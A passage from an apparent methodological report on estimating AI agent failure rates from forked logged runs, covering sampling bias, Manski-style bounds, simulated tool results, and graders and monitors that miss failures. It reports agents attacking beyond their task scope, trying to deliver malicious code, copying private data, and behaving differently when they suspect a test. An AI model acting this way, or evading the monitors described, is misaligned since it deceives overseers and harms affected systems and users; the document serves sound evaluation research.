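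The endings of the unflagged runs can also be used to bound their failure rate. If none of the 9,800 runs had failed, the 95% upper bound would be 0.03%, lower than 3,000 new forks could achieve.

The logged endings have to come from the agent and conditions the evaluator wants to measure. Flagged runs that a safety system halted have no usable ending, so the evaluator has to fork them. If the forks test a newer model or an added warning, the old endings come from a different agent or different conditions, and most of the new forks should again go to unflagged states.

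## Bias that no reweighting removes

Weighting and stratified sampling require every state to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. They also assume that a fork behaves as the original run would have and that the grader detects failures. If any of these conditions fails, the evaluator can sometimes bound the resulting error or test for it, but sometimes can only disclose it.

### States with no chance of selection

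If an evaluator forks only flagged states, the unflagged ones have a selection probability of zero, and reweighting the flagged states cannot correct for their absence. The economist Charles Manski analysed this kind of problem in 1989. The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that when outcomes are missing for part of a population, the data do not determine the average but still limit the values it can take.

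In the 10,000-run example, the monitor flags 2% of runs, and forks from flagged states fail 20% of the time. The evaluator has no forks from the other 98%, so their failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%:

lowest p = 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.4%

highest p = 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 1 = 98.4%.

This range is as wide as the unflagged share, 98 points. Manski and Molinari (2020) faced the same problem early in the pandemic in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By 6 April 2020, only 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had taken a test, so the worst-case range for the infection rate was at least 98 points wide in each place.

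The range is this wide because it includes absurd cases, such as an agent that fails in every run that looks normal. Added assumptions can exclude them, but flagged forks can't show whether the assumptions are true.

| Added assumption | Range for p | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% to 98.4% | – |
| Unflagged states fail no more often than flagged ones | 0.4% to 20% | The monitor reacts to noise, and dangerous runs look calm |
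| Unflagged states fail at most 1% of the time, as they did with the previous model | 0.4% to 1.4% | The new model fails in new ways |
| The monitor flags at least half of the runs that go on to fail | 0.4% to 0.8% | The monitor's hit rate comes from known incidents, which are easier to catch |
| Unflagged states fail as often as flagged ones | 20% | The monitor works |

The true rate, 0.498%, is inside every range except the last.

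Manski and Molinari made an assumption equivalent to the one in the second row. People usually needed symptoms or contact with an infected person to get a test, so the infection rate was probably no higher among the untested. Even so, the range for Illinois was 0.1% to 51.7%. The assumption is riskier for agents. The noise-driven monitor described earlier flagged 5% of runs, with an average V of 0.1%. Assuming that the other runs were no more dangerous would give a range of 0.005% to 0.1%, which excludes the true rate of 0.5%.

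An assumption about error rates can also restrict the answer before anyone looks at the data. Manski and Molinari assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative test results were wrong. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, points out that their upper limit on the infection rate could then never fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative. Similarly, if an evaluator allows that 10% of the forks that passed grading might be failures, the upper limit on the failure rate stays at 10% or more even if the grader finds no failures. Stoye instead limits the share of infected people that the test detects, which does not restrict the infection rate. An evaluator can likewise assume that the grader recognises, say, at least 90% of failures.

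Forking a random sample of unflagged states narrows the range of possible values for p, the overall failure rate, far more reliably than any assumption. The range is then as wide as the share of runs that still can't be forked, and even a small share matters when failures are rare. If 5% of runs can't be forked because they contain confidential data, and the rest fail 0.5% of the time, p could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5.5%.

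Calculating this bound requires knowing how many runs are out of reach. When Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts, nobody knew they were missing, so nobody could have calculated the bound. Known exclusions are easy to disclose. Williams and colleagues list the traffic they left out of their ChatGPT forecasts, including temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, and say their rates best represent the remaining traffic.

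### Picks with unrecorded probabilities

A red-teamer who browses transcripts might have picked many different states, but nobody recorded the probability of picking each one, so the evaluator can't calculate weights. The evaluator can still do a sensitivity analysis by assuming a limit on how strongly the picks favoured some states over others, working out how far the estimate could move within that limit, and repeating this with looser limits.

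Stoye does this with odds, similarly to earlier work by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. A state with a 20% chance of being picked has odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Suppose that among states that look alike in the evaluator's records, the odds of being picked differ by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, the picks among those states are effectively random. If Γ is 2, one state may have had twice the odds of another because of something the red-teamer noticed but nobody recorded.

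Suppose 1,000 runs reach a state in which the agent has found a password and not reported it. A red-teamer forks 100 of these states, and 20 of the forks fail, so the odds of failure among them are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the red-teamer favoured states prone to failure by the full factor Γ, the odds of failure among the other 900 states are 0.25/Γ. If the red-teamer avoided such states just as strongly, the odds are 0.25 × Γ. With a Γ of 2, the odds for the 900 states are between 0.125 and 0.5, a failure rate of 11.1% to 33.3%. Including the 100 forked states, the failure rate for all 1,000 is between 12% and 32%.

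| Γ | Failure rate among the 1,000 states |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 12% to 32% |
| 5 | 6% to 52% |
| No limit | 2% to 92% |

These ranges leave out the chance error from having only 100 forks. If the evaluator is sure that the red-teamer did not avoid dangerous states, the upper end is 20% in every row. Reporting how large Γ can get before a conclusion stops holding also helps. Here, the claim that more than 10% of such states lead to failure holds until Γ reaches about 2.6.

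Γ can't be estimated from the picks, and a value that seems generous may be far too small. In the 10,000-run example, the odds of being flagged are about 250 times higher for runs that will fail than for runs that won't. An evaluator who treated all 10,000 states as alike and allowed a Γ of 5 would get a range starting at 5%, ten times the true rate. The evaluator therefore needs to group the states by task, depth and monitor score first, so that Γ only has to cover what else the reviewer noticed. If the reviewer opened only failed runs, states in successful runs had no chance of being picked, and no finite Γ is large enough.

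A related method works without a count of the states the red-teamer passed over, which few red-teamers have. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, describe a version by Aronow and Lee in which the unknown selection probabilities may vary between two fixed limits. If the upper limit is twice the lower, the failure rate could be anywhere from 11%, if the 80 successful forks get double weight, to 33%, if the 20 failed forks do. Miratrix and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming that the outcomes have a certain shape, such as a symmetrical distribution. This suits their example, the test scores of Aymara students in Chile, but it barely narrows the range for outcomes that are only pass or fail.

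*Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) says it is often reasonable to assume that unknown selection probabilities have a lower limit above zero. This assumption is plausible for people who may or may not answer a survey, but less plausible when a red-teamer skipped a whole folder of transcripts, because the lowest probability is then zero and the worst-case bounds apply.

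### States that no log contains

Logs record what earlier agents did on earlier tasks. If a new agent can send email and the old one couldn't, no logged state contains a half-written email, and reweighting can't add such states.

For single replies, Williams and colleagues found that old starting points contributed less to the worst forecasts than the software mismatch described earlier did. The two errors sometimes partly cancelled out, so a forecast can be accurate by luck.

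The way people use a model also changes during its deployment. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes in use may not fully explain this, because OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during this time. Williams and colleagues tentatively advise taking starting points from the most recent traffic.

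Testing new models on old conversations may not work after a sudden change in what models can do. Oversampling risky conversations would not help if none of them triggers the new failure. The problem is probably worse for agents than for single replies, because each action changes what the agent sees next. After 50 steps, a new agent may be in a situation that its predecessor never reached.

An evaluator can check whether the new agent reaches kinds of states missing from the log by running it from the start on a random sample of current tasks and counting the runs that do. If none of 300 runs does, the share of such runs is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence, and they can add at most about 1 percentage point to p. Deciding what counts as the same kind of state takes judgement. Nobody can sample tasks that users haven't invented yet, so for those the evaluator can only disclose which tasks,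 dates and model the log covers.

### States that cannot be restored

Dropping states that can't be restored selects the sample a second time. In Shen and colleagues' study, only 74% of the coding runs replayed exactly. If only 74% of the flagged states in the 10,000-run example could be restored, and 20% of the forks from those states failed, the failure rate for all flagged states could be anywhere from 14.8% to 40.8%. For unflagged states with a measured failure rate of 0.1%, the range would be 0.07% to 26%.

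These ranges are often wider than necessary, because the log may already show how the unrestored runs ended. If those runs failed about as often as the restored ones, dropping them probably caused little bias. If they failed more often, the evaluator can use their logged endings in place of forks, as long as those endings meet the conditions described earlier.

Another option is to simulate what is missing. Williams and colleagues did this for roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using a language model to write the results of the agent's commands. They did this to keep an unreleased model from acting on live systems, where it could do the harm they hoped to predict. They sampled the sessions at random, but only from those with the complete code available, so some selection had happened before the simulation began.

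To make its results realistic, the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past command results, and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw one real and one simulated continuation. Without these aids, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

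A simulation that a judge mistakes for a real session could still change how often the agent fails. Williams and colleagues tested this more directly by also letting GPT-5.4 continue its own sessions with simulated tools, and it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. Evaluators can run the same check whenever they have logged endings to compare with.

Replacing a long history with a summary can also change the state, even if the summary is accurate. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about real harm at different points of its attack, the model almost never acknowledged any just before the software summarised the history for the second time, but did so about 40% of the time right afterwards. These were answers to questions, so the risk of an attack may have changed less. If the full history still fits into the model's context, an evaluator can fork from both versions and compare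 the failure rates.

### Forks that the agent recognises as tests

Suspicion can bias a fork in either direction. An agent that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more freely than it would in reality, while an agent that thinks somebody is testing its alignment may behave better. If the agent already had the suspicion in the original run, it is part of the logged state and does not bias V, although the run may then be weak evidence about real use. Restoring or editing the state biases V when it adds new clues.

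Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their experiments with the UK AISI incident because it so often reasoned that its environment was simulated. In their 100 new scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%. The 32% rate at which GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code might therefore differ in a real exercise.

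The opposite problem affects the newer Claude models. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of these runs, while later Claude models mentioned this much more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

Discarding the forks where the agent voices suspicion doesn't remove this bias. Suppose the agent voices suspicion in 40 of 100 forks and fails in none of them, and it fails in 12 of the other 60. The failure rate is 12% across all forks and 20% after discarding those 40. But without the suspicion, the agent might have failed in none, some or all of the discarded forks. If the suspicion had no effect on the other 60, the failure rate without any suspicion could be anywhere from 12% to 52%.

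Automated testing tools sometimes make such selections themselves. In the tests in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a model playing the evaluator could rewind a conversation and try again, and it often did so when the tested model refused or suspected it was being tested. UK AISI therefore reports whether a behaviour occurred on the last branch, whether it occurred on any branch, and the share of branches on which it occurred. If a model suspects a test on only the first of three branches, these results are no, yes and one third, so reporting only the last branch would hide the suspicion.

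Models can also notice that someone else wrote their history. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed models transcripts in which earlier turns, supposedly their own, described serious misconduct. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of these transcripts. This figure has no control group because the researchers had no transcripts of serious misconduct that Opus 4.5 had written itself. In a controlled test with harmless preferences, such as for one type of video game over another, it recognised 9–35% of the inserted text that contradicted its preferences and never disowned text it had written.

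Some of the clues come from formatting. When the evaluation software Inspect reloaded messages, it inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's turns. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason to think the turns weren't its own, and removing them changed how often models disowned a history. Some models were also more likely to claim coding runs as their own if the runs had succeeded, so a model's denial that it wrote a history isn't reliable evidence that the history looks artificial.

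When Wang and colleagues asked models only to continue a conversation with a replaced turn, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, but it may still have affected them. In the preference test, Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual answer without identifying the text as foreign, and across all the models, recognising inserted text and resisting it were almost unrelated. An evaluator therefore can't rule out this bias by searching the forks for mentions of the replacement.

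Restoring an agent's own history, unedited and in its original format, avoids most of these clues. The evaluator can check the setup by forking ordinary runs this way and comparing their endings with the logged ones. Edited histories and other models' histories need a control, such as an edit of the same length that changes nothing important. A control won't reveal an agent that recognises the test in both conditions and says nothing about it, so the evaluator can only disclose that possibility.

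### Conduct already in the history

An agent that has spent 60 turns on an attack may carry on partly because it has already started. In the scope-reminder experiment described earlier, Anthropic told Mythos 5 to deal only with the hosts, services and accounts named in its task. The results for each position show how quickly the model's own turns weakened this instruction:

| Position of the reminder | Replays that stopped |
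|---|---|
| Last item in the context | 90% |
| One model turn earlier | 55% |
| Two model turns earlier | 45% |
| Three model turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

An evaluator who tried a reminder only at the last position would conclude that it nearly always works, while one who tried it only three turns earlier would conclude that it usually fails.

An agent's tendency to continue the behavior in its history biases V(h) when another model or an evaluator wrote that history, as in UK AISI's sabotage test, and reweighting can't remove this bias. If the agent wrote the history itself, the tendency doesn't bias V(h), because natural runs that reach the state contain the same earlier turns and the tendency is part of what V measures.

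Forking from several earlier points can show where the failure rate rises, but it doesn't isolate the tendency, because V would also rise as the agent gathered the passwords and access it needed. A better test keeps the same passwords and access but attributes the earlier conduct to somebody else, for example in a handover note from another agent. Adding the note edits the history, so this test needs a control too. At a minimum, the evaluator should disclose who wrote the history and how much misconduct it already contained.

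### Failures that the monitor and the grader both miss

A random sample of unflagged states helps only if the grader recognises the failures that follow. Suppose the agent copies private data into a file that anyone can read in another 100 of the 10,000 runs, and neither the monitor nor the grader treats this as a failure. The true failure rate is then 1.5%, but correctly weighted forks will still give an estimate of 0.5% on average.

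The Rogan–Gladen estimator is a standard correction for imperfect tests. If the grader never raises false alarms, the estimator divides the measured failure rate by the share of failures the grader detects. In this example, the evaluator may have measured that share as 95% on failures the monitor had already found, which would raise the estimate from 0.50% to 0.52%. For the copied data, the share is zero, so no correction is possible.

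Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an extreme case from a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of the 100 test conversations in one batch, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as problems with cart contents or order confirmation. Zhang et al. point out that when a gate flags no failures, no reweighting of its output can recover the true failure rate.

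The software picked up some of the missed defects. The language model that judged quality wrote notes about possible bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. It had no category for most of these problems and filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the model's scores, and failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing reply or a violation of a fixed rule. So before blaming a model's judgement, an evaluator should check what the grading software does with it. These numbers come from a single agent and from test conversations that favoured difficult cases, so they may not carry over to other agents.

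Adding a second automatic grader usually helps less than it would if the graders' errors were independent. If two graders each miss 20% of failures, both will miss only 4% when their errors are independent, but close to 20% when the second repeats nearly all of the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of automatic judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the main decision model tested, and the errors remained correlated when the researchers used each company's more expensive models.

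A grader that uses different evidence from the monitor is less likely to share its blind spot. If the monitor reads the agent's reasoning, the grader can instead compare files, permissions and network traffic before and after the run. A rule that looks for newly public files would catch the copied data, but only if somebody had already thought to include that rule.

People can also read a random sample of the forks that the grader passed. If a reviewer who recognises every failure reads 300 and finds none, the failure rate among the passed forks is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. The limit rises to about 6% if the reviewer recognises only 17% of failures, which is the rate at which auditors fully identified planted flaws in the sabotage study described earlier.

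Comparing two reviewers' labels can show roughly how many defects both missed. When Zhang and colleagues had two annotators label 80 conversations independently, one reported defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. If they missed defects independently, about one more conversation contained a defect that neither noticed. The real number may be higher, because some defects are hard for everyone to see. An evaluator can only disclose how the grading worked when no available reviewer or rule can recognise a failure.

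### What flagged forks alone can support

With only flagged forks from the 10,000-run example, an evaluator can say that the agent's overall failure rate is probably at least 0.4%, or about 0.3% after allowing for chance with 200 forks. This lower bound is valid if the monitor used no hindsight, the forks came from one state per run, the restored states were faithful, and the grader raised no false alarms. The evaluator can't give a useful upper bound without further assumptions.

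A red-teamer who has ten striking examples but no record of the search can say only that the failure is possible, and can't give even a lower bound on its rate. Yang and colleagues make the same point about red-teaming with prompts, where finding an input that causes a failure does not establish how often it occurs. A fall in the flagged rate from one model to the next also doesn't show that the overall rate fell.

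Other people can judge such results only if the report includes these facts about the selection:

- **Source of the runs:** the model, tasks, dates and conditions, the number of runs, and which ones were left out.
- **Chooser:** who or what chose the states, and whether they had seen the agent's reasoning, later steps or the outcome.
- **Counts:** how many states were eligible, flagged and forked, and how many came from the same run.
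- **Probabilities:** the recorded chance of selection for each state, or a statement that nobody recorded it.
- **Restoration:** how many states could not be restored, and what was simulated, summarised, edited or written by another model.
- **Forks:** how long they ran, how many were discarded or rewound and why, and whether the same forks served to choose the states and to measure the failure rate.
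- **Grading:** what counted as a failure, what evidence the grader used, and how often it misses failures that the monitor also missed.

Most of these facts are easy to record during the evaluation. The selection probabilities are the hardest to reconstruct afterwards, because reviewers rarely remember the transcripts they skipped as uninteresting.
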